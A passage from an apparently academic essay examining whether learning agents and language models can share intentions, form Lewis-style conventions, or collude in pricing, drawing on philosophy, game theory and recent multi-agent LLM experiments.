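Gilbert sets three criteria that any account of shared intention should meet, and argues that accounts built from personal intentions meet none of them.

**Disjunction.** People can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to carry it out. Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon decides to go only halfway, but says nothing. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says they intend to go to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true, and that it would still be true if she had secretly given up as well.

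**Concurrence.** Unless there is some special understanding, each party to a shared intention needs the others' concurrence to change it, cancel it or withdraw from it. Suppose Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops in town when Queenie announces that she is not going any further. Rom may well think that she can't just decide that, since they are on their way to the shops. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded.

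**Obligation.** Each party owes it to the others to act as the shared intention requires. Earlier on the same walk, Queenie slows down, Rom tells her to hurry up, and she says sorry. By apologizing, she accepts that he had the standing to complain.

The disjunction criterion seems the weakest. One could equally say that Olive's answer to Pam was honest but out of date, especially if both hikers had given up. The concurrence criterion poses a more serious problem for Bratman, since anyone can drop a personal intention just by changing her mind. Making each person's intention depend on the other's does not help much, because one person can then end both intentions by changing her mind.

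Bratman's counterexample to the obligation criterion is a pair of duet singers who each announce that they reserve the right to stop at any time. They seem to share an intention to sing without owing each other anything. Gilbert replies that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. That is possible, but it makes the criterion hard to test, because she could say the same of any apparent case of shared intention without obligation.

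In her own account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to *intend as a body* to do something, which means acting, as far as possible, like a single body with that intention. When Ned and Olive lose heart and no longer have personal plans to act, their joint commitment remains.

If both policies in the grim-trigger pair changed overnight, nothing else about the agents would make it true that they still intended to cooperate. Two programs that exchanged messages could be different, because a log that both can read might preserve their commitments after both had stopped acting on them. A researcher could then check whether an agent treats the log as binding, for example by seeing whether it asks its partner to release it before it changes course, which the grim-trigger agents have no way to do.

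### A collective goal without a shared intention

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, require much less. They want to distinguish acting jointly from acting in parallel without first deciding which mental states are involved.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia start from a point about language. "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" describes something each leaf did, but "The tiny leaves blocked the drain" describes something they did only together. Goals can be collective in the same way. They propose that an outcome is the *collective goal* of several agents' actions if some state, structure or situation coordinates all the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. Shared intentions can do this, but so can the scent marks and other signals of fungus-farming ants.

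Two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain, each unaware of the other, track the same bear, shoot at the same moment and kill it with their combined shots. Two friends from a city hide in a tree together and kill a bear the same way. All four hunters want the bear dead, but only the friends have a collective goal, because only their actions are coordinated towards that end. Butterfill and Sinigaglia do not claim that this account of collective goals is correct. They report that audiences disagree about almost any such pair of cases, and suggest looking for the mechanisms that coordinate the actions instead of collecting more intuitions.

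With trained agents, a researcher can test this by interfering with what each agent observes about the other and seeing whether the outcome becomes less likely. Two always-cooperate agents would carry on as before, like the villagers, but the grim-trigger agents would defect about three-quarters of the time if they received random reports of the last round.

The agents' sensitivity to each other helps them cooperate while they are learning, because the threat of permanent defection gives each a reason not to drift into exploiting the other. Once they are frozen, neither can drift, and the same sensitivity only means that a single slip would end cooperation for good. They would then cooperate more reliably if they ignored each other. There is therefore a good case that the learning pair has a collective goal, but a weak case that the frozen pair does, unless the history of training counts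 as part of the "situation" that coordinates them.

### Keeping the partner informed

Computer scientists needed definitions that a programmer could use. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed in 1990 that intention is choice plus commitment, so an agent does not drop a goal just because something else has come up. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for commitment with a household robot called Bobby. Bobby is sent out for beer but turns back when somebody asks it to clean the house, then abandons the cleaning when somebody else asks it to clear snow off a car. An agent with a *persistent goal* of getting beer would keep trying until it believed that it had the beer or could never get it.

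Two agents can each have a persistent goal without having a joint one. Suppose two friends are searching a wood for a lost dog, and each is determined to continue until the dog is found or the search is hopeless. If one of them finds it, she has no further reason to search, so she could drive home and leave the other searching without violating the definition.

Levesque, Cohen and José Nunes repaired this in *On Acting Together* (1990). They first define a weaker kind of goal. An agent has a *weak goal* to bring something about if one of these holds:

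- It does not believe that the thing has been achieved, and wants it to be.
- It believes that the thing has been achieved, and wants both partners to believe this mutually.
- It believes that the thing is impossible, and wants both partners to believe this mutually.

Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* if they meet two conditions. First, they mutually believe that the goal has not yet been achieved and that both want to achieve it. Second, they will continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it can be false.) The friend who finds the dog can stop searching, but she then has the goal of telling her partner. This definition falls between Bratman's and Gilbert's, because a partner who comes to believe that the goal is achieved or impossible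 can leave without permission, but not without trying to tell the other.

One could test a trained pair by giving one agent private evidence that the joint task is finished or hopeless, along with a way to tell its partner, and seeing whether it does. The most informative trials are those where the agent gains more by staying silent, for example because it benefits from its partner's wasted effort. An agent that reports only when it benefits from reporting has learned a useful behavior, but not necessarily a commitment to its partner. The grim-trigger agents cannot pass this test because they have no way to report. Steady cooperation also fits the definition awkwardly, because agents maintain it rather than achieve it, though "cooperate until round 20,000" would fit.

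### What would the agent do if it already had what it wanted?

The definition of a joint persistent goal assumes that agents have goals and beliefs, which is reasonable if a programmer wrote them in. If an agent's policy was learned, we have to find out whether it has them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for a single agent. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without water. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

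More precisely, an agent that follows a policy π intends to cause an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π′ with the outcome guaranteed,

and guaranteeing any less would not have been enough. An agent may need several outcomes guaranteed before it would switch, and then it intends all of them.

For one of the grim-trigger agents, the outcome can be its partner's continued cooperation. At δ = 0.95, the agent's present policy earns 60, while always defecting would earn 24. If the partner were certain to cooperate regardless, always defecting would earn 5 in every round, or 100 in total. The agent would do better to defect if its partner's cooperation were guaranteed, so it cooperates in order to keep its partner cooperating. Defecting is already the better policy if the guarantee covers just the 13 rounds after the first defection.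 The same calculation applies to the partner.

So each agent intends the other's cooperation and values its own only as a means, which falls well short of a shared intention. Bratman allows people to take part in a joint activity for different reasons, but he requires each to intend that they succeed through the other's intention. One could test for this by replacing the partner with a hand-written copy of grim trigger, which has never learned or wanted anything. The agent would behave the same way, so nothing in its behaviour suggests that the partner's intention matters to it.

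This calculation assumes that payoffs represent what the agent wants. Ward and colleagues also give a version without this assumption, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far right of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ran straight past, so it had not been running to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course.

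Under this version, the result for the grim-trigger pair depends on whether the agent is frozen. If the researcher guarantees the partner's cooperation and leaves learning on, the agent will sooner or later try defecting, find that it earns 5, and switch to defecting. A frozen agent will see that both cooperated in the last round and cooperate again. By the behavioural test, the learning agent intends its partner's cooperation and the frozen one does not, although they have the same four-entry table.

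The test can also mislead when it guarantees an outcome by telling a language model about it, because the added text may change the model's behavior for other reasons. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating.

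### Two agents as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) argues that a group counts as a single agent when a simpler model, with one decision-maker pursuing one goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including when somebody intervenes. Its first example is an actor-critic system, in which the critic learns to predict rewards accurately and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Together they behave like a single agent pursuing reward, although neither part has that goal.

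Almost anything counts as an agent if we can choose its goal freely. A stone, for example, is perfectly rational if it is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy would be different in some different circumstances. They prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' policies do not respond to changes in the rest of the system, given a technical condition on how the detailed model maps onto the simple one. This bears directly on frozen pairs, because a frozen policy may choose different actions after different rounds but follows the same rule whatever happens to the payoffs or the partner.

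To test whether a pair that is still learning acts as a single agent, one can change the payoffs, let the agents adapt, and compare the result with what a single agent would do. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 7. A single agent that maximized the pair's combined payoff would switch from mutual cooperation to having one side exploit the other, because this now yields 7 per round instead of 6. Two agents with separate goals could easily keep cooperating, since mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. If the pair did keep cooperating, it would not be a collective agent with the goal of maximizing combined payoff, though another goal might fit its behavior.

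Treating a group as one agent can help predict what it does even if its members share no intention. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, that voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When countries used median voting, this method reduced the prediction error by 88.6%, compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9.3%. Even under median voting, though, the citizens were outvoting one another, which does not by itself mean that they intended the result together.

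### Where the verdicts part

| Definition | Pair still learning | Frozen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Conditions not met: no repair, no plans to mesh | Same |
| Searle | No: nothing that could be a "we" attitude | Same |
| Tuomela and Miller | No: mutual belief is missing | Same |
| Gilbert | No: no joint commitment | Same |
| Butterfill and Sinigaglia | Probably a collective goal | Doubtful |
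| Joint persistent goal | No: no means of reporting | Same |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural test | Each intends the other's cooperation | No intention |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Depends on how the pair adapts to new payoffs | Not a non-trivial agent |

The two agents meet some of the definitions only while they are still learning, and none of the definitions they meet is Bratman's, Searle's or Gilbert's account of shared intention. This is awkward for research on frozen policies, because the behavioural definitions require an ability to adapt, which freezing removes.

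### Reading intentions into a lookup table

A grim-trigger policy is a list of four actions, and anyone who has the list can predict everything the agent will do, so saying that the agent intends something seems to add nothing. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition of intention covers a very broad range of systems. It would presumably include a thermostat, which switches the heating off if the room is certain to be warm anyway.

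The usual reply is that ascribing an intention to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system will do. Ward and colleagues say their definition fits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues use prediction as the only test of collective agency. On this view, the thermostat is not a problem, because it has only a minimal intention, and ascribing that intention helps us predict very little.

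For the frozen pair, the reply fails by its own standard, because the table already predicts everything and is shorter than any description of the agent's aims. For the learning pair, if the payoffs change tomorrow, nobody yet has the table that the agents will end up with, but somebody who knows that each is trying to secure the other's cooperation while giving up little in return can make a reasonable guess. A frozen policy is like a shopping list, which intends nothing itself, although its writer did and would have written a different one in different circumstances. Whether a system is frozen does not fully settle the question, however. A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to its prompt, so ascribing an intention to it might predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tried.

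A failed prediction can also count against ascribing an intention. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents had intended to keep prices high with any rival, we would expect them to have done so with new partners, but they largely failed. But their learning was frozen, so they had no chance to try again. A fairer test would let them relearn and measure whether they returned to high prices faster than agents starting from scratch reached them.

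Calling an intention *shared* is justified only if it predicts something that two separate intentions would not. Ten thousand rounds of mutual cooperation fit either hypothesis. The predictions differ when one agent can let the other down without suffering for it. Suppose one agent learns that the next round is the last, and its partner does not know. An agent that considers only its own payoff will defect and get 5, while an agent that shares an intention to cooperate to the end has a reason to cooperate and accept 3.

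## When is a shared habit a convention, and is a convention an agreement?

American drivers reliably keep to the right because they expect other drivers to, and keeping left would have worked as well. Keeping right is therefore a convention, and it does not require drivers to share an intention with everyone coming the other way. If learning agents can have conventions, they can coordinate without interlocking plans or a "we" attitude.

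In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how such a regularity can exist without an explicit or tacit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that language made the problem pressing, since, as Bertrand Russell remarked, elders who could not yet speak could hardly have met and agreed to call a cow a cow. John Locke had appealed to tacit agreement, in which nobody has explicitly agreed but everything else is as if they had, which leaves open what "everything else" includes.

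### The definition, clause by clause

Suppose two delivery robots often meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Lewis's definition, a regularity R is a convention in a population if the following things are true whenever its members face the situation, and are common knowledge among them:

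1. All the members follow R.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
4. If all but one of them conform, everyone wants the last one to conform too.
5. Clause 4 would also hold for some other regularity, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R.

(Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.)

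Suppose both robots keep right. This is an equilibrium, because neither robot would gain by changing sides itself. Clause 4 also requires each robot to prefer that the *other* keep right, and each does, because it would score 0 if the other moved. Clause 5 makes conventions arbitrary, in that everyone could have done something else instead. Everybody breathes, but breathing is not a convention because we have no alternative to it.

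Clause 2 separates a convention from a shared habit. Two robots whose wheels pull to the right would pass each other smoothly every time, but they would keep right whatever they expected of each other. An engineer could tell the difference by putting a robot among others that keep left. A robot following a convention should switch sides once it learns what to expect, but one with a faulty wheel would keep blocking the corridor.

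The philosopher Tyler Burge thought Lewis credited people with too much understanding of their alternatives. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional. For Burge, it is enough that the practice arose by historical accident and that people could have learned a different one with similar effort. This version is easier to apply to learning agents, because a researcher can retrain the robots from new random starting points and see whether they sometimes end up on the left, without establishing what they know about alternatives.

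### Can cooperation be a convention?

Neither cooperating nor defecting, as a single move, can be a convention in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation fails because an agent whose partner cooperates would rather defect. Mutual defection also fails clause 4, because an agent that defects would rather its partner cooperated.

The economist Robert Sugden nevertheless thinks that cooperation in the repeated game can be a convention. His example is two academics who swap houses every summer. Each could save effort by leaving the other's house in a mess. They might settle on a forgiving tit for tat, in which each answers a defection with a fixed number of defections and then cooperates again. Someone who defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Each always prefers the other to cooperate, even when the rule calls for the other to punish, so this is not a convention in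 Lewis's sense. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf would in effect drop clause 4.

That may be unnecessary if the agents choose whole policies. Compare grim trigger with a turn-taking policy, in which the row agent defects in odd rounds and the column agent in even rounds, and each defects forever once anyone breaks the pattern. With the payoffs used so far and a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are:

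| | Other plays grim trigger | Other takes turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 60, 60 | 21.1, 25.8 |
| **Take turns** | 23.1, 22.8 | 51.3, 48.7 |

This has the same structure as the corridor. Each agent does best by matching the other and does better when the other matches it. Grim trigger therefore satisfies clause 4, and turn-taking provides the alternative that clause 5 requires. Turn-taking is worse for both, but Lewis does not require the alternative to be equally good. Always defecting would not have qualified as the alternative. An agent that always defects earns 24 against grim trigger and only 20 against another defector, so it does better when its partner does not conform.

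The result depends on offering the agents only these two policies. An agent that faces grim trigger also earns 60 by playing tit for tat or by always cooperating. It has a reason to keep cooperating but no reason to keep its own threat, so it no longer prefers to conform to grim trigger in particular. Describing the regularity as cooperation alone, without any threat, doesn't solve this, because an agent whose partner always cooperates does better by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore at best an awkward fit for Lewis's definition, since each agent's reason to cooperate depends on the other's threat and not on its own.

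### How agents pick the same option

Nothing in the corridor game favours right over left. Lewis took his explanation of how people choose from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought they look for an option that stands out, a quality called salience. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Precedent can create salience. If two robots happened to keep right last time, right stands out the next time, and more so after each success.

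Gilbert objected that salience by itself gives nobody a reason to act. Knowing that an option stands out helps me only if I can assume that it also stands out to you and that you will choose what stands out.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests language models on a game in which this assumption fails. One model is shown either a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first model can reveal the animal, which takes 5 off their score, or signal with a light, which takes nothing off. Since they have no convention about the light, their best choice is to reveal the animal and be sure of 5. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and described this as the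 natural convention.

The models did worse when the researchers told them they were playing with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from paying to reveal the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution to the original game, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid much less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning did make Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay more often.

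### Conventions that follow a signal

Two agents can also coordinate by observing the same event outside the game. Suppose two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one who prefers that restaurant gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. In one equilibrium, each independently goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, but they then meet only four times in nine and each earns 2/3 on average. If they both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each earns 1.5 on average.

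The game theorist Robert Aumann called an arrangement like the coin toss a correlated equilibrium. Each party does best by following the signal as long as the other does. Traffic lights are another example. Vanderschraaf and the philosopher Brian Skyrms argue that we should think of conventions as correlated equilibria, which would include some conventions that Lewis excludes. Suppose that whoever already holds an object will fight for it and the other will yield, and that fighting leaves both worse off than yielding. Neither gains by departing from this rule, but each would prefer the other to yield every time, so clause 4 fails. Vanderschraaf adds that each party must want its intended action to be common knowledge, which rules out patterns that depend on being unpredictable.

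Two pricing programs that both raise prices whenever a public index of fuel costs goes up could have a convention of this kind. But many learning algorithms are only guaranteed to reach something weaker, which Skyrms calls a quasi-convention. In a quasi-convention, following the signal is the best plan for a party that must commit before seeing it, but a party that has already seen it might do better by departing from the plan. No-regret algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best single fixed action would have done, reach a quasi-convention on average. Two such programs might move their prices together even though one of them would gain by ignoring the signal on some days.

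### How much must the parties know?

Lewis requires all five clauses to be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve when messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured. General A proposes to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it, and so on.

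No number of messages is enough. If none arrives, B has not heard of the plan. Suppose k deliveries are too few but k + 1 are enough. The sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the recipient must also attack even if the message is lost. But then k deliveries are enough, which contradicts the assumption. Each delivery adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires all the levels.

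Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, thinks that real generals could sensibly attack after a few messages, and would find it hard to justify staying in camp after seventeen. In similar experiments, many people choose the equivalent of attacking. Lederman attributes the conclusion that the generals would never attack to the assumption that they commonly believe each other to be rational, meaning that each will attack only if he believes the other will. He shows that if they believe this only up to some finite level, however high, both generals can be rational and still attack without common belief that they will.

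Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) raises a similar problem using probabilities. In a version with two sellers, 40% of days are busy, and on those days both sellers would gain if they both raised their prices, but only Seller 1 can tell when a day is busy. On a busy day, Seller 1's computer sends a message to Seller 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost, and each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost. Each seller sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If both choose the price that suits the day, they earn 10 each. If only one raises its price, it loses 20 and the other gets 0. If both choose the unsuitable price, they each get 0.

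Provided that Seller 1 does not raise its price on quiet days, neither seller will ever raise its price in equilibrium:

- If Seller 2's computer has sent nothing, there is a 94% chance that the day is quiet, so Seller 2 keeps its usual price.
- If Seller 1's computer has sent one message, Seller 1 knows that the day is busy. Either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or the confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is thus a 53% chance that Seller 2 received nothing and will keep its price. Raising would earn Seller 1 at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8, so it keeps its price too.
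- If Seller 2's computer has sent one confirmation, it is again more likely that this message got lost than that the reply did. Seller 1 has then still sent only one message and will keep its price, so Seller 2 does the same.

The same argument applies however many messages they send. After a hundred messages, both sellers know that the day is busy, and each knows that the other knows, but they still keep their usual prices.

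A weaker condition than common knowledge explains when coordination is possible. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989 that a fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. In the example, a seller needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will raise its price before it is worth raising its own. But each seller is only 47% sure that the last message its own computer sent got through, however many messages the computers have exchanged. If a seller lost only 5 by raising its price alone, it would need to be only one-third sure, and there would be an equilibrium in which Seller 1 raises its price on every busy day and Seller 2 does so whenever it receives a message. How sure the parties must be of each other therefore depends on how much they would lose from a mismatch.

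Lewis may never have required an endless series of beliefs. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that his idea of common knowledge was very different from the later formal versions, though other scholars think the gap is smaller. In Cubitt and Sugden's reading, common knowledge begins with a public fact, such as two robots having just passed each other on the right. This gives each robot a reason to believe that both will keep right again, and a reason to believe that the other has the same reason. If they draw inferences in the same way, the chain of *reasons* has no end, but neither has to follow it far. This condition is more plausible for people and machines than the one theorists usually attribute to *Convention*. It would also answer much of *contra common knowledge*, an Alignment Forum essay arguing that common knowledge never occurs in the real world.

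### Conventions that evolve

Evolutionary game theorists explain conventions without assuming that anyone knows what anyone else knows. In a model called replicator dynamics, the share of a population that uses a strategy grows when the strategy does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Suppose a large fleet of corridor robots meet at random. If 60% of them keep right, those robots pass successfully 60% of the time and the others only 40% of the time, so keeping right spreads to the whole fleet. If 60% had kept left at the start, keeping left would have spread instead. Skyrms showed that simple signalling systems can also evolve this way, and concluded that chance rather than salience decides which system evolves.

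Cooperation can spread from a very small minority. If every agent either plays grim trigger or always defects, and each meets a randomly chosen partner for a whole repeated game, grim trigger earns more than always defecting once it makes up about 2.7% of the population. But once everyone cooperates, agents that always cooperate do just as well as grim trigger, so they can spread by chance until too few grim trigger agents remain to keep defectors out.

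In a model by the economist H. Peyton Young, agents usually choose the best reply to what others have done recently and occasionally choose at random. A run of random choices can move the population from one convention to another, so in the long run it spends most of its time in the convention that is hardest to dislodge.

Young criticized replicator dynamics as an account of people, who act on beliefs and desires instead of inherited programs. The criticism applies much less to software that learns by repeating what has worked. Sugden's more general objection is that learning from experience requires the parties to extrapolate in the same way. If two robots have met ten times, always on a Monday, and always kept right, one might learn "keep right" and the other "keep right on Mondays". They would need something like a shared sense of salience to learn the same rule. Two copies of one program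 may already share this, but programs from different companies may not.

### Language models that settle on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for conventions in groups of 24 language-model agents. At each step, they picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention any agents besides its partner. With each of the four models tested, the agents reached a common letter, and with three of them they did so within about 15 rounds of 24 pairings. Groups of 200 also reached consensus.

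The letters were not equally likely to win, even when individual agents had no initial preference, because small asymmetries in how agents respond to earlier rounds add up as they interact. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time. They almost always repeated a choice that had succeeded and switched after one that had failed. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

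The experiment also tested the consensus by adding agents that always chose the losing letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn it, depending on the model and the letter. Agents that switch when their partners do are following more than a fixed habit, so their switching is better evidence of a convention than the original consensus.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may only have been reproducing what they had read about such experiments. They showed the rules to 14 models, most of which recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that an agent can recognize the game without knowing which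 letter will win, and that a memorized script would not explain why minorities can overturn a consensus. They also asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. This helps their case against memorization, but it also means that the agents do not satisfy Lewis's knowledge clause, because an agent with no information about the other 22 cannot know that everyone in the group uses the same letter.

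Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that list order explained the speed of some agreements. Ten of the twelve models he tested usually formed conventions, and in five of those, each of the first twenty pairings already matched, always on the first name in the list. When he gave every agent its own shuffled list, these five models still settled on the same name, but they needed between 75 and 129 interactions. Before, they had needed 50, the fewest his test could detect. The instant matches resemble the two robots with faulty wheels. The slower ones involved some adjustment, though the agents clearly favoured the winning name from the start.

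It is hard to tell whether the agents act on expectations, as clause 2 requires. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 simulations in which 16 agents each interacted with three neighbours. A rule that predicts the partner's choice fitted the agents' behaviour better than a rule that repeats whichever choice has been most rewarding. But the prompt asked the model to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which invites prediction, so the finding may not carry over to agents that learn from rewards alone. Many groups never agreed on a single letter, although neighbours matched about nine times out of ten, so a group can contain several local conventions. Agents may not need even a local convention to communicate. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations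 that communicated with 95% success because listeners had learned each speaker's individual language.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the live models with fixed tables that gave the probability of each word for every possible memory. Groups of these frozen policies still formed conventions because their memories changed. Agents can therefore form a convention without changing their policies, if they can remember enough of what has happened.

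In most cases, sufficiently large groups always settled on the same one of two words, sometimes the one that individual agents had initially tended to avoid. Either word would have served equally well, so the outcome is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures arbitrariness by how likely each outcome was to emerge, and by that measure these conventions are hardly arbitrary.

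### What an agreement adds

Gilbert thinks that Lewis's account leaves out, even for human conventions, the sense that one *ought* to conform. A social circle could have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few people still sent them, because everyone thought they should. Lewis's definition rules this out, since it requires people to conform. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms. If I break one, I act against my own preferences and those of others, who will probably reproach me or trust me less. Gilbert answers that this shows only what usually happens, since rational agents could satisfy every clause of the definition without thinking that anyone ought to do anything.

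The naming-game agents seem to be a good example of convention without obligation. When a partner chose a different letter, they usually switched letters. They had no means of complaining, but nothing in the results suggests they treated a mismatch as a wrong rather than as information about what to choose next. Allowing conventions without obligations may be a weakness in Lewis's account of thank-you notes, but it makes his definition useful for machines, which might have such conventions.

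An agreement requires more than a convention does. A driver who moves to a country where people drive on the left can switch sides without the consent of the drivers at home. In Gilbert's account, someone who has agreed to share a car to work needs the other party's consent to leave the arrangement, because the two have made a joint commitment. An agreement can also require a party to do something that no longer suits it, whereas a convention lasts only while conforming is worthwhile for each party, given what it expects the others to do.

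Not every agreement is a convention, either. Two people can agree to do something once, with no habit or precedent behind it, and they can agree on the only plan that would work. An agreement can start a convention, as when two robot manufacturers decide that their machines will keep right, and the convention can continue after everyone has forgotten the decision. A convention can also make agreement possible by giving the parties a recognized way to accept an offer, such as a handshake. Two learning agents that had settled on such a signal would still have to use it to accept an offer.

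## What does it show when agents punish a deviation?

A driver who expects everyone else to keep right has no reason to keep left, so the convention needs little enforcement. High prices are harder to sustain, because when one seller charges a high price, its rival can usually earn more, at least for a while, by charging slightly less. If both keep their prices high anyway, the first explanation economists look for is punishment for price cuts.

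*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of collusion from the economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Under this definition, firms collude if their strategies reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. The definition does not mention messages or promises, so two pricing programs can meet it without exchanging any.

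High prices alone don't show that two programs have reached an agreement, because programs can charge them by mistake. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning agents deciding how much to produce held back output, which keeps prices up. But the agents held back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. An agent with no memory cannot punish a rival for deviating, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that these agents had failed to learn what was best for them. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, describes how two programs can also fail to learn to undercut each other if they happen to experiment with the same prices at the same time, because neither finds out what it would earn by being the cheaper one.

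A firm whose program makes such a mistake could earn more by replacing it, so the high prices may not last. If undercutting would start a costly price war, neither firm has that reason to replace its program.

### When a threat deters, and when it is credible

With the payoffs used so far, grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. A defector gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the gain and the discounted loss are equal. A shorter punishment can also work if the agents care enough about the future:

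| Punishment | Deviator's loss | Deters if |
|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | 2δ | never, since δ is below 1 |
| Two rounds | 2δ + 2δ² | δ is at least 0.62 |
| Permanent | 2δ/(1 − δ) | δ is at least 0.5 |

Two Pavlov agents punish for one round, which is why deviating against Pavlov paid slightly.

A threat can deter even if the punisher would not want to carry it out. At δ = 0.95, two copies of tit for tat are in equilibrium, but once one has defected, the other would earn more by continuing to cooperate than by retaliating. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be in the punisher's interest. They call a set of policies *subgame perfect* if each is a best response to the others in every situation, on-path or off-path. Grim trigger is subgame perfect, because an agent that expects its partner to defect forever can do no better than defect too.

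The economist Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s how to build credible threats from a few parts. For two agents, his *simple penal code* needs only three sequences of play: the normal one and a punishment for each agent. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, set out the rules, which come to this:

1. The agents follow the normal sequence until one of them deviates alone.
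2. Whenever an agent deviates alone, from any sequence, both switch to the start of that agent's punishment.
3. If both deviate at once, they carry on with the sequence they were following.

The plan counts as a simple penal code only if it is subgame perfect, which can be verified by checking single deviations. At every point in every sequence, what an agent gains by deviating once must not exceed what it loses when its own punishment begins in the next round. Deviations during a punishment are also punished. An agent that refuses to punish the other triggers its own punishment, and one that resists its own punishment has to start it again.

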